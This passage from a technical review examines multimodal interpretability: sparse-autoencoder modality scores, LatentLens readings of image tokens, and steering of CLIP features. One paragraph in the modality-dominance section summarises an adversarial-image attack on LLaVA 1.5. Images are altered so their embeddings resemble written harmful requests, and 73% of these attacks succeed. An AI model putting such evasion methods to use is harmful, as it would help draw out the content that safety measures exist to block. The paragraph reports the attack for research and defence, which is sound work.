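The team then trained both versions on a million image-caption pairs from LAION, a large web collection, using six contrastive models. They counted a feature as bimodal if images accounted for 5% to 95% of its energy.

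Functional alignment is the total bridge score of feature pairs with at least one bimodal member, divided by the total for pairs in which both are unimodal. Distributional agreement compares the odds that bimodal features account for the match between the image and text distributions with the odds expected from their energy alone. A value of 1 means that bimodal features contribute to the match in proportion to their energy. The last column shows the drop in retrieval accuracy after removing the unimodal features. Each cell lists the ordinary SAE first.

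| Model | Explained variance | Functional alignment | Increase | Distributional agreement | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.33 → 4.23 | 12.9 times | 2.6 → 4.6 | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 0.79 → 0.79 | 1.57 → 4.09 | 2.6 times | 3.9 → 4.8 | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.75 → 0.74 | 4.07 → 16.0 | 3.9 times | 4.4 → 8.2 | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.76 → 0.75 | 8.74 → 16.6 | 1.9 times | 9.8 → 16.5 | 0.001 → 0.000 |
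| SigLIP | 0.79 → 0.78 | 1.37 → 2.18 | 1.6 times | 8.8 → 35.0 | 0.023 → 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.71 → 1.48 | 2.1 times | 8.2 → 18.2 | 0.007 → −0.006 |

Functional alignment increases by more than an order of magnitude in the smaller CLIP, but only 1.6 to 4 times in the other five models. The paper's claim that the larger increase holds across models is therefore incorrect.

The abstract also says that bimodal features carry the entire correspondence, but SigLIP2's ratio of 1.48 doesn't support that. If all the bridge scores were positive, that ratio would mean that bimodal features carry 60% of the correspondence, and CLIP's ratio of 4.23 would mean 81%. These percentages are rough because some scores can be negative, like those of the markers in the banana example.

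In four of the six models, the ratio was above 1 before the team added the constraint. This seems to contradict the finding that almost all features are unimodal, but the 5% threshold for calling a feature bimodal is low. A feature that gets 90% of its energy from images looks nearly unimodal in a histogram but counts as bimodal here, so a bridge between it and a purely textual feature counts towards the bimodal total.

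### Does the constraint find sharing or create it?

The constraint pushes images and captions to activate the same features, and functional alignment measures how much of their similarity comes from those features. A shared feature also has a cosine of 1 with itself, which automatically raises its bridge score. Some improvement in functional alignment was therefore almost guaranteed.

Dhimoïla and colleagues reply that the constraint was harmless in the synthetic test when concepts were separate. On real models, it lowered explained variance by at most 0.022, so the shared description fits nearly as well. They also report that a significant number of unimodal features in the ordinary SAE had directions that pointed towards the opposite modality, and that such features almost disappeared with the constraint. This improvement is largely indirect, because the added term acts on features that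 an image and its caption share.

However, a comparison of SAE types weakens the case. The team trained several ordinary types on the smaller CLIP, at two sizes. JumpReLU is a ReLU with a learned threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Functional alignment, 4,096 features | Recall lost | Functional alignment, 32,768 features | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 0.134 | 1.71 | −0.024 |
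| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 0.06 | 1.41 | 0.028 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 0.05 | 1.77 | 0.024 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 0.05 | 2.71 | 0.089 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Matching pursuit with the constraint | 4.23 | 0.12 | 2.69 | 0.052 |

The thirteenfold increase is the constrained SAE's gain over the lowest-scoring ordinary type. Its gain over TopK is about twofold. In the larger dictionary, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE does as well as the constrained one (2.71 against 2.69). Removing unimodal features also harmed retrieval less in the small TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries than in the constrained one. So the constraint is one way to obtain shared features, but perhaps not the most important one, since the type of SAE and the size of its dictionary matter about as much.

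The Iso-Energy assumption is doubtful for real captions, which leave out much of what a picture shows. If grass is visible in 30% of photographs but only 3% of captions mention it, a perfectly shared grass feature has ten times as much energy on images as on text, and a modality score of 0.91. A strict Iso-Energy requirement would exclude this feature, but the wide threshold for bimodal features and the small $\beta$ make this less of a problem in practice.

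The results are best taken as proof that a largely shared dictionary exists for these models and describes their embeddings almost as well as an ordinary one. As with the choice between seeds, a good fit doesn't show which dictionary the model uses. The number of unimodal features in one SAE is therefore weak evidence of how far a contrastive model represents images and text separately. Training the constrained SAE on shuffled captions would be a stronger test of sharing. If as many bimodal features appeared as with correctly paired captions, and they accounted for as much of the similarity, the constraint would be creating them.

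### Removing the unimodal features

The constrained SAE divides the modality gap into parts that researchers can inspect. Most of its features are bimodal and have moderate energy, but a few are unimodal and have very high energy. These resemble the markers in the banana example. In one SAE, the high-energy text features had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to each other. No two were ever active together, but almost every text activated one of them, so they amount to small variations on a constant.

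Weaker unimodal features are more specific. Some image features respond to badly cropped pictures or to logos, and some text features respond to news or to lists of names. One text feature responds to both ink cartridges and birthdays. Others have no obvious pattern, even in their strongest examples.

Dhimoïla's team removed all unimodal features and rebuilt the embeddings from the rest. They compared this with subtracting each modality's average from the rebuilt embeddings. The table gives retrieval accuracy on LAION, where the task is matching each image or caption to its partner among 256 candidates.

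| Model | All features | Bimodal features only | All features, averages subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.2% | 76.0% | 89.8% |
| CLIP-L | 90.9% | 89.1% | 91.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.2% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| OpenCLIP-L | 96.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| SigLIP | 90.7% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 30.7% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

(SigLIP2's low scores are not the SAE's fault, since its original embeddings reach only 36% on this collection.)

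In the larger models, removing the unimodal features and keeping only the bimodal ones preserved nearly all of the retrieval accuracy, which is good evidence that the unimodal features contribute little to matching. The smaller CLIP lost 12 points. On COCO, all six models lost between 3 and 10 points, so the claim that removing unimodal features does no harm is too strong.

Subtracting the averages preserved accuracy better than removing unimodal features in every model, but it mixed the two modalities less. For CLIP, removal reduced the earth mover's distance between image and text embeddings from 0.68 to 0.36, while subtraction left it at 0.69. Removal also worked better on another dataset. With averages computed on LAION, the image and text averages on COCO were still 0.35 to 0.51 apart after subtraction, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 after removal.

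These comparisons all use the SAE's reconstructions, which are considerably worse than the original embeddings. On ImageNet, reconstruction alone lowered CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 35%, and the other models lost 22 to 30 points. Removing the unimodal features changed little after that, but it could still affect information in the original embeddings that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### From a ruby to a sapphire

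If bimodal features represent the same content in both modalities, adding them to an image embedding should change the content it represents, but the result should still represent an image. In an example from Dhimoïla and colleagues, combining a picture of a ruby with the text "is not red but blue" should lead to a picture of a sapphire.

In an idealised version, the coordinates stand for red, blue and modality. The ruby image is (1, 0, 0.5) and the text is (−1, 1, −0.5). Their sum is (0, 1, 0), which has the right colour but lies halfway between images and texts, where there are no real embeddings. Adding only the bimodal part of the text, (−1, 1, 0), gives (0, 1, 0.5), which is where an image of a blue stone should be. This assumes that the text encoder represents "not red" as a reduction in red, which is far from certain.

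The team tested the idea on FashionIQ, a collection of clothing photographs with captions that describe how one item differs from another. They first measured how well a simple classifier, based on the distance to the tenth-nearest target, could tell the edited embeddings from those of real target images. A score of 0.5 would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. With ordinary addition, the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. With only the bimodal part, they fell to between 0.61 and 0.77. (For CLIP, the paper gives 0.77 in one place and 0.63 in another.) The edited embeddings are much closer to those of real images, but the paper overstates the result by calling them "in-distribution".

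Search improved slightly in all six models. The average share of correct items found among the top 10 and top 50 results rose by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. This fits the earlier finding that a constant gap does little harm when all the candidates are images, so removing the modality part improves the query's position more than the ranking of the results.

### Sharing by design

Another approach is to build the sharing into the SAE. *VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one encoder for both modalities and a separate decoder for each. The encoder computes activations from distances, so that embeddings with similar meanings activate the same features. In the banana example, a single feature could then be active for both inputs. The image decoder would turn it into (1, 0, 0.5) and the text decoder into (1, 0, −0.5).

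This removes the conflict between sparsity and sharing, since each input needs only one active feature. But the feature now has two directions, and the decoders don't require them to be similar. Because the design makes features shared, the evidence has to come from whether the images and texts that activate a feature have the same meaning. Shen and colleagues report that using these features to strengthen the match between modalities improved CLIP-style classification and reduced hallucinations (descriptions of things not in the picture).

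Non-negative contrastive learning instead trains the embeddings to share features across images and text. A small network on top of CLIP turns each embedding into a list of non-negative numbers, and the contrastive loss applies to these lists. Two lists can have a positive dot product only if both have a positive number in the same position. An image and its caption therefore cannot become similar through a bridge between an image-only feature and a text-only feature.

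### Scoring CLIP's own coordinates

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, compared this non-negative version with an SAE and with CLIP's original coordinates. They took the 20 images and the 20 texts that activated each feature most, embedded them with separate image and text encoders, and scored how much more similar the items in each set were to one another than random samples were. Images scored highest for the non-negative version, with an average of 0.43, compared with 0.39 for the SAE and 0.38 for CLIP's coordinates. Texts scored highest for the SAE, with an average of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the non-negative version and 0.52 for CLIP's coordinates.

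To sort features by modality, Yan's team introduced the Modality Dominance Score. For $M$ image-caption pairs, it is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|x_i^{(d)}|}{|x_i^{(d)}| + |y_i^{(d)}|}$$

where $x_i^{(d)}$ and $y_i^{(d)}$ are the values of feature $d$ for image $i$ and its caption. It looks like the modality score, but it averages the ratios of individual pairs instead of comparing two averages. If a feature has the values 10 and 1 for one pair, and 1 and 3 for another, the dominance score is 0.58 and the modality score is 0.73. Features more than one standard deviation above the mean count as image-dominant, those more than one below count as text-dominant, and the rest count as cross-modal.

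These cut-offs are relative, so a feature's category depends on the other features in the model. If the scores followed a bell curve, 68% of the features would count as cross-modal, however far the mean score was from 0.5. The reported share of cross-modal features ranged from 34% to 82% across CLIP and three related models.

Applying the score to individual coordinates creates a more basic problem. In the banana example, the modality coordinate is 0.5 for the photograph and −0.5 for the caption. Because the score ignores signs, this coordinate scores 0.5 and looks perfectly cross-modal, although it represents only modality. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the scores of the two active coordinates from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25, but leaves every similarity between embeddings unchanged.

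The evidence that the categories are meaningful is mixed. Yan and colleagues removed each group from the embeddings of a large CLIP model and tested how well a simple classifier could still label COCO images and captions. Removing the image-dominant group lowered image accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, but removing the same number of random coordinates lowered it to 75.7%. Caption accuracy was 68.3% after removing the text-dominant group and 69.3% after removing random coordinates. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small.

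The paper also describes cross-modal features as the majority, but only 44 coordinates in this test are cross-modal, while 426 are image-dominant and 554 are text-dominant. The stated cut-offs cannot produce these group sizes, because scores spread that widely would have a larger standard deviation than the one used to define the cut-offs.

A test with adversarial images showed a much clearer difference between the groups. The researchers altered a harmless landscape image so that its CLIP embedding resembled that of a picture of a written harmful request, and 73% of attacks on LLaVA 1.5 with such images succeeded. They then altered the images again to bring selected coordinates close to those of a harmless example. The success rate fell to 25% with text-dominant coordinates, 35% with cross-modal ones, 54% with random ones and 63% with image-dominant ones. The groups therefore contribute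 differently, even if the score is a poor guide to whether an individual coordinate is shared.

### Sharing as a side effect

All the SAE designs so far reward or build in some agreement between image and text. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, instead constrained only the image side. They trained one SAE on both image and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL, a generative model, so their results don't directly answer the question for CLIP.

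Their method first groups neighbouring patches that attend strongly to one another, on the assumption that such patches show the same thing. It then adds two penalties to the SAE's loss. One of them, group sparsity, is in its general form

$$\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{i} z_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on patch $i$. If one feature covers four patches of a bench at strength 1, the penalty is 2. If four different features each cover one patch, it is 4, so the SAE does better to use the same feature throughout the bench. The other penalty, exclusive sparsity, discourages a feature from covering several different regions, such as both the bench and the grass around it.

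At layer 15, the overlap between a region and its best-matching feature rose from 0.516 to 0.594. The overlap is the number of patches both cover divided by the number either covers. At layer 5, the share of features with consistent image and text explanations rose by 4.3%, and Liao and colleagues report an average gain of 3.1%.

The gain in consistency is small, and the judges were language models working from written descriptions of the image regions. But neither penalty rewards a feature for having the same meaning in images and text, so the objection to the Iso-Energy constraint does not apply to this result. Consistency probably improves because a feature that mixes a bench with grass has no single meaning for its texts to match, and separating the two on the image side makes a match possible.

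## What do image tokens mean inside a language model?

In a generative VLM, image tokens enter a language model that first learned to process text. Each text token enters as a vector from a fixed list, with one vector for each entry in the model's vocabulary. An image token can be any vector the connector produces, and it usually matches none on the list. Image tokens also have much larger magnitudes than text tokens, often by a factor of 10 to 100. These differences might seem to require a lot of retraining before the language model could use image tokens.

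In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) joined three frozen language models to three frozen vision encoders and trained only a small connector for each of the nine combinations. After 96,000 training examples, the combined models' captions averaged 6.0 out of 10 when judged by GPT-4o. Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model and the encoder, scored 8.5.

Language models may be able to process almost any sequence of vectors after a little adjustment. Alternatively, the connector may produce vectors like those the language model already computes for text. This would be easier if vision and language models converge on a similar structure, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds. If the connector does produce such vectors, researchers should be able to read an image token by finding the text with the most similar vector.

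### Three ways to read an image token

Three methods score an image token $h$ against many reference vectors, each labeled with a word, and return the words whose vectors score highest. They differ in where the reference vectors come from.

The simplest method uses the input embeddings. If $e_j$ is the vector with which vocabulary entry $j$ enters the language model, the score is

$$s_j = \cos(h, e_j)$$

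The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, uses the model's output end instead. To predict the next word, a language model takes the dot product of its final vector with an output vector $u_j$ for each vocabulary entry, and converts the results into probabilities. The logit lens does the same with the vector from any layer:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_j)}{\sum_k \exp(h \cdot u_k)}$$

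LatentLens compares the image token with words in context. Krojer's team ran 2.99 million phrases through each language model. The phrases came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with descriptions of their parts. The team stored vectors from eight layers, with up to 20 contexts for each vocabulary entry. If $r_{j,t}^{(m)}$ is the vector at layer $m$ for word $t$ of phrase $j$, the score is

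$$s_{j,t,m} = \cos\big(h,\, r_{j,t}^{(m)}\big)$$

The image token and the word may come from different layers.

Context matters because a word has the same input embedding for all its meanings. Suppose the first coordinate stands for buildings and the second for tales. The input embedding of "stories" might be (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 0), an image token for the upper floors of a building. By a middle layer, the word's vector might have moved to (1, 0.1) in "building with many stories" and to (0.1, 1) in "bedtime stories". Its cosine with the image token would then be 0.995 in the first phrase and 0.10 in the second.

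The logit lens has a different weakness because it uses the output vectors, which serve to predict the next word. For a picture containing the written word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". Krojer's team also tried adding a trained correction for each layer to the logit lens, which raised the share of interpretable tokens from 7.1% to 8.9% in one model but lowered it in three others. The correction learns to imitate the last layer's predictions, which for an image token need not describe the image.

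### The LatentLens results

For each model and layer, the researchers took 100 random image patches and gave GPT-5 the top five words from each method. They also gave it the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words was concrete (naming something visible in the box), abstract (naming a related idea) or global (naming something elsewhere in the picture).

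Across the nine combinations and six existing VLMs, 68% of tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens.

The results behind these averages vary widely between layers and models. In the nine combinations, the logit lens worked for less than 25% of tokens in the early layers but for 60 to 80% in late layers of the models built on OLMo, an open language model. Input embeddings worked for 34 to 62% of tokens in the OLMo models and for less than 20% in those built on Qwen2. LatentLens worked for 60 to 85% of tokens almost throughout.

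Results for the existing VLMs varied more. LatentLens averaged 86% on Molmo-7B-D and between 55 and 62% on LLaVA 1.5 and Qwen2-VL. It averaged only 33 to 35% on two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, so the abstract's claim that most tokens are interpretable in every model and layer is wrong for these two.

Three of the nine combinations used DINOv2, which learned from images without any text, and their tokens were about as interpretable as the others. With the language model LLaMA3, DINOv2 scored 77% and SigLIP 62%. An encoder therefore doesn't need to be trained on captions to provide tokens that resemble text. But the connector did learn from captions, and it was a three-layer network that could change DINOv2's vectors a lot. A linear connector did almost as well as the network for CLIP, but the team did not report that test for DINOv2. Readable tokens did not guarantee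 good captions, since the DINOv2 models averaged 4.4 out of 10 and the CLIP and SigLIP models averaged 6.8.

### How demanding is the criterion?

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With $p_e$ at about 0.51, kappa is 0.68. This is substantial agreement, but it was calculated over all three methods together, including easy cases in which the logit lens returned fragments of computer code. The agreement also shows only that GPT-5 applies the criterion much as the researchers do, and the criterion is lenient.

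A token passes if at least one of its five words fits. If each word independently had a 10% chance of fitting by accident, 41% of tokens would pass. The five words often resemble one another, which would lower this figure. Global matches make accidental passes more likely, because a word can fit by naming anything in the picture.

The choice of phrases also favours LatentLens. All its words come from descriptions of photographs, and words such as "white", "building" and "background" fit many pictures. The other two methods search the whole vocabulary, which includes word fragments and code. LatentLens also completes fragments into whole words before they go to GPT-5. A fairer comparison would give all three methods the same list of words, which might narrow the gap between 68% and 24%.

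Krojer and colleagues report no direct control for chance matches, such as showing GPT-5 a token's words with a different picture. Two of their other experiments give a rough idea of the chance level. After 100 training steps, when the connector had learned very little, about 12% of tokens passed in the combination of OLMo and CLIP. In a version trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, about 38% passed because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Some of these matches may have been correct, given the task, so 38% probably overstates the chance level. After training on captions, 72% of tokens passed in the combination of OLMo and CLIP, but the 33 to 35% for the two large VLMs is hard to distinguish from generic matches.

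The criterion requires little precision. With only 0.1% of the text vectors, an average of 58% of tokens in three combinations still passed, compared with 72% with all of the vectors.

Only 16% of the matches, pooled over ten models, were global, while 65% were concrete and 19% abstract. If tokens split in the same proportions, about 44% of all tokens would have a concrete match. This is a more cautious estimate than 68% for the share of tokens that can be read as their own part of the picture.

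The words also may not show how the language model uses a token. Krojer's team acknowledge they don't know whether their interpretations affect the output. They tried deleting interpretable and uninterpretable tokens to compare the effects on captions, but considered the results too preliminary to report.

### Early image tokens resemble middle-layer text

LatentLens searches text from several layers, so it also shows which layer's text an image token resembles most. Image tokens at the input mostly resembled text from the middle layers, not the first layers as one would expect. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the closest matches at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest text came from layer 16 regardless of the image token's own layer. Krojer's team call this the Mid-Layer Leap and also found it in all six existing VLMs.

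This makes sense if the connector maps image features to meanings. A word's vector starts out the same in every sentence and takes on the meaning of its context over several layers. An image token comes from an encoder that has already combined information from the whole picture, so it may not need the early layers' processing. Image tokens also change little at first. In the frozen models, their cosine similarity to their own input vectors often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers, while text tokens' similarity to theirs often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

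However, image tokens may keep their direction simply because their vectors are long, whether or not they need further processing. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives. If the update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the vector, the cosine similarity between the vector before and after the update is 0.71 for a vector of length 1 and 0.9998 for one of length 50.

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, provide independent evidence for the link to the middle layers. They found that informative image tokens have lengths typical of the middle layers, and report that feeding these tokens directly into those layers is sufficient.

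They also found that about 40% of image tokens carry no information specific to the picture. Some of these are nearly the same for every image, and others resemble no text and receive little attention from the rest of the model. Removing both kinds did not reduce performance. The remaining share, 60%, is close to LatentLens's score on LLaVA 1.5, but nobody has checked whether the two methods pick out the same tokens.

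The nearly constant tokens include the outlier tokens, which earlier research said store information about the whole image. Fan's team dispute this because the average outlier tokens of different images had cosine similarities above 0.99. But two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by 0.14, so the tokens could still hold some information about the image. Removing the outlier tokens does no harm, which is better evidence that the model doesn't need them.

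### Evidence that correspondence comes late

LatentLens finds readable tokens at the input, but two earlier studies found that image tokens correspond to language mainly in the middle or late layers.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to LLaVA 1.5. In 170 photographs with large objects, they checked whether the top word for each patch of the object was the object's name. The name was the top word for 23.7% of these patches in the best layer for each photograph, which was on average layer 25.7 out of 33. In a small version of Qwen2-VL, the name was the top word for only 6.5% of patches, again in late layers.

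This test is much stricter than GPT-5's because it accepts only one word from one method. A patch of a sweater that decodes to "diam", presumably from a diamond pattern, would fail. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) gives a similar example from LLaVA, where tokens on a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward.

In LLaVA, the information about an object is already concentrated in its own patches at the input, many layers before it shows up in the logit lens. Neo's team tested this by replacing image tokens at the input with an average token. Replacing an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576, made LLaVA fail on 72% of the objects it had previously mentioned in its descriptions. Replacing 40 random tokens made it fail on only 2%.

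The logit lens can also fail in late layers. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, report that it often works badly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They blame the mixing of image and text tokens, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since image tokens usually come before the question and can't receive information from later tokens. They also argue, more convincingly, that the usual training loss does nothing to keep image tokens close to the output vectors of the right words. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image tokens in late layers decoded to commas and articles. When the researchers removed a direction common to text, words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" appeared. A low logit lens score can therefore result from the method as much as from the token itself.

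Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used SAEs instead of the output vectors. They trained a linear connector between a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen language model, Gemma 2. Because Gemma's weights had not changed, they could use existing SAEs trained on its text activations, one for each layer. They measured how well each SAE reconstructed the image tokens and what share of its features was active. They also removed features that were active too often, then asked GPT-4o whether the descriptions of the three strongest remaining features matched anything in the picture.

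All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, and Venhoff's team conclude that image tokens don't correspond to Gemma's language features before that layer. Their reconstruction error may make the early layers look worse than they are, because it isn't corrected for vector length. A token vector ten times as long has 100 times the squared error, even if the SAE's proportional error is the same. Longer vectors may also push more features over their activation thresholds. The test with descriptions is less affected by length, so it is the best evidence that the correspondence appears late.

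### Recognisable images from layer 1

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) started from text instead in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. To represent "Jupiter" at a given layer of Gemma 3, they took the word's activation and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey picture over 600 steps to make its image tokens point in the same direction as the word's representation. For this comparison, they subtracted the average token of a grey picture from the image tokens and gave more weight to patches that already resembled the word.

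Such a search can easily produce noise that happens to affect one model. To discourage this, the researchers built each picture from coarse and fine layers, shifted it randomly and added noise during the search. They then asked GPT-5, which was not used in the search, to name what the picture showed in one word. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the direction for "Jupiter" must have contained information about how the planet looks.

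With a hint about the category, such as "What animal is in the image?", GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals made from layer 1, about 70% of seasons, 50% of activities and 30% of celebrations. The result for seasons is weaker evidence, because random guessing among four possible answers would score 25%. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals, at about 45%. It is very unlikely to guess "giraffe" or "octopus" by chance, so the animal results are convincing evidence, but there were only ten animals.

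Some pictures contained the written word instead of the thing it names, and the researchers did not count how many. These pictures still show a correspondence between image and text, but only between a word and its printed form, as when CLIP mistook an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod.

Recognition also fell to almost zero at layers 15 and 20 for most categories and recovered only partly in later layers, so the correspondence did not grow steadily with depth. Recognition did not collapse in InternVL 3, which the team tested only on animals. Failure at a particular layer is weak evidence, because the search may have missed an image that exists.

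### Do the results conflict?

The four studies look for different kinds of correspondence.

| Study | What it compares image tokens with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | The model's output vectors | The top word is the object's name |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Text features of the same layer | The features fit the tokens and match the picture |
| Krojer and colleagues | Words in context, from several layers | One of five words fits the picture |
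| Wybitul and colleagues | One word's direction at the same layer | GPT-5 recognises a picture made to match it |

The Mid-Layer Leap could explain most of the disagreement between the first three. If image tokens at layer 2 resemble text from layer 12, an SAE trained on text from layer 2 will fit them badly, as Venhoff's team found. LatentLens can still find the match because it searches other layers. By the middle of the network, text and image tokens at the same layer are similar enough for the SAEs to fit the image tokens. A direct test would apply a middle-layer SAE to early image tokens, after adjusting for length.

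That doesn't explain the pictures from layer 1, since Wybitul's team compared images and text at the same layer. Subtracting the averages may explain part of the difference. In the cat-and-dog example, a larger modality gap might put a cat's image token at (1, 0, 5) and the word "cat" at (1, 0, −5), for a cosine of −0.92. Subtracting averages of (0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, −5) leaves two identical vectors. Venhoff's SAEs received the image tokens without this correction. Gemma 3's language model had also learned from images and text together, while Venhoff's Gemma 2 had not adapted to images.

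Another limitation of synthesising a picture to match a word is that ordinary photographs might not match it. Wybitul and colleagues tested this with 100 photographs of apples and 100 of oranges. In the early and late layers of Gemma 3, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other. In the middle layers, both words were closer to random noise than to either fruit when the researchers averaged the patches, but using only the best-matching patch still distinguished the fruits. These results support a correspondence between words and real photographs in the early layers, but the test covered only two words.

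At least some image tokens therefore already correspond to text when they enter the language model, so the older view that they become language-like only in late layers is too strong, even though the logit lens most easily turns them into names there. It is still uncertain how many image tokens from an ordinary photograph correspond to text at the input, because LatentLens is the only one of these methods that counts them at that point, and its criterion is lenient.

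## Does a feature's description predict what the model does?

If the pictures that activate a feature most strongly all show dogs, the label "dog" describes a correlation. The feature might respond to the grass that dogs often stand on, and the model might not use the feature when naming the animal. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats an SAE's explanation as a hypothesis to test. Researchers can change the picture to see what activates the feature, and change the feature's activation to see how it affects the model's output.

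### What ablation and steering can show

Ablation removes a feature's contribution from an activation vector $h$, and steering adds to it. For a feature with direction $d$ and activation $z$,

$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - z\,d, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + s\,d$$

where $s$ is the steering strength. If ablating a "dog" feature makes the model stop mentioning the dog, the model was using something in that direction.

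A model may use a feature even if removing that feature doesn't change the output. Suppose a model answers "dog" whenever the activations of a fur feature and a muzzle feature add up to more than 1, and both are at 1.5. Removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both changes it. Removing a feature can also change the output merely because it produces a vector unlike any that the model normally processes. Subtracting random vectors of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from this general disruption.

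Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that it does so on ordinary pictures. The side effects of steering also grow with its strength. Suppose a feature's direction has a dot product of 0.9 with the output direction for "dog" and 0.1 with the one for "sofa". At a normal activation of 2, the feature adds 1.8 to the score for "dog" and 0.2 to the score for "sofa". At a strength of 50, it adds 45 to "dog" and 5 to "sofa", which could be enough to make the model mention a sofa when it describes a picture of a beach.

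### What makes a feature activate

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced the activations of CLIP features back to the patches that caused them. These patches often differed from the ones where the features were most active. One feature looked like a detector for open mouths, but its activation also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better label. Inserting the identified patches restored or suppressed activations more effectively than inserting the most active patches. A label can pass this test even if the feature has no effect on the model's output.

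*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses pictures to show what changing a vision transformer's features does. It starts from a feature of the model's summary token and finds the active patch features that influence it. It then shifts the patch vectors along a combination of those features' directions and converts the result back into a picture. Patch features that support the same summary feature can differ in what activates them and in what changing them does, so one description may not fit them all. The decoder that produces the picture may also add details that the patch vectors don't contain.

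### Steering CLIP

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured the effects of thousands of features. They set one feature at a time to a fixed strength on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature's steerability is the sum of the squared changes, averaged over pictures:

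$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

Here $P_i(v)$ and $\tilde P_i(v)$ are the probabilities of word $v$ for picture $i$ before and after steering. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. A "dragon" feature did this for "dragon", while an "apache" feature promoted several helicopter-related words, such as "aviation" and "rescue". Many others had almost no effect or promoted hundreds of words. Joseph's team suggest that such features may not matter to CLIP's output, may work only in combination, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

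The score behind the 11% doesn't take the descriptions into account, so the 11% is not the share of features whose descriptions predict their effects. A feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" gets the same score as one that promotes two synonyms. The test also used a steering strength of 150, above which nothing more changed. At that strength, the feature's direction probably outweighs everything else in the picture's representation, so the test mostly shows which words lie closest to that direction.

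Steering SAE features reached more words than steering neurons because the SAE has many more directions. Steering a quarter of the features (roughly 12,300) reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering a quarter of the neurons (192) reached about 50. The neurons therefore reached more words per unit, and the share of steerable units was similar for both.

Steering can improve a model's accuracy even if nobody knows what the features mean, so better accuracy after steering is not evidence that a feature's label is right. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that steers CLIP using each picture's most active SAE features but not their descriptions. With a larger CLIP model, the method raised accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than with a smaller one.

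### Removing features from CLIP

Joseph's team also removed features that they expected to cause particular mistakes. One test used photographs of celebrities, where hair colour can mislead CLIP about gender. The team set to zero the features that were more active on average for blond people. Accuracy on the group that CLIP classified worst rose from 77.8% to 81.1% in the two best of 12 layers. These percentages are consistent with a group of 180 pictures, so the gain would be six pictures.

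In a second test, CLIP had to tell waterbirds from land birds when the background was misleading. Removing background features raised accuracy on the worst group from 22.4% to only 24.6%. The gains were larger when the researchers accepted a loss of up to 4% on the other groups. Worst-group accuracy then reached 86.7% for faces and 36.6% for birds. Removing neurons chosen in the same way hardly helped with faces and did not help with birds.

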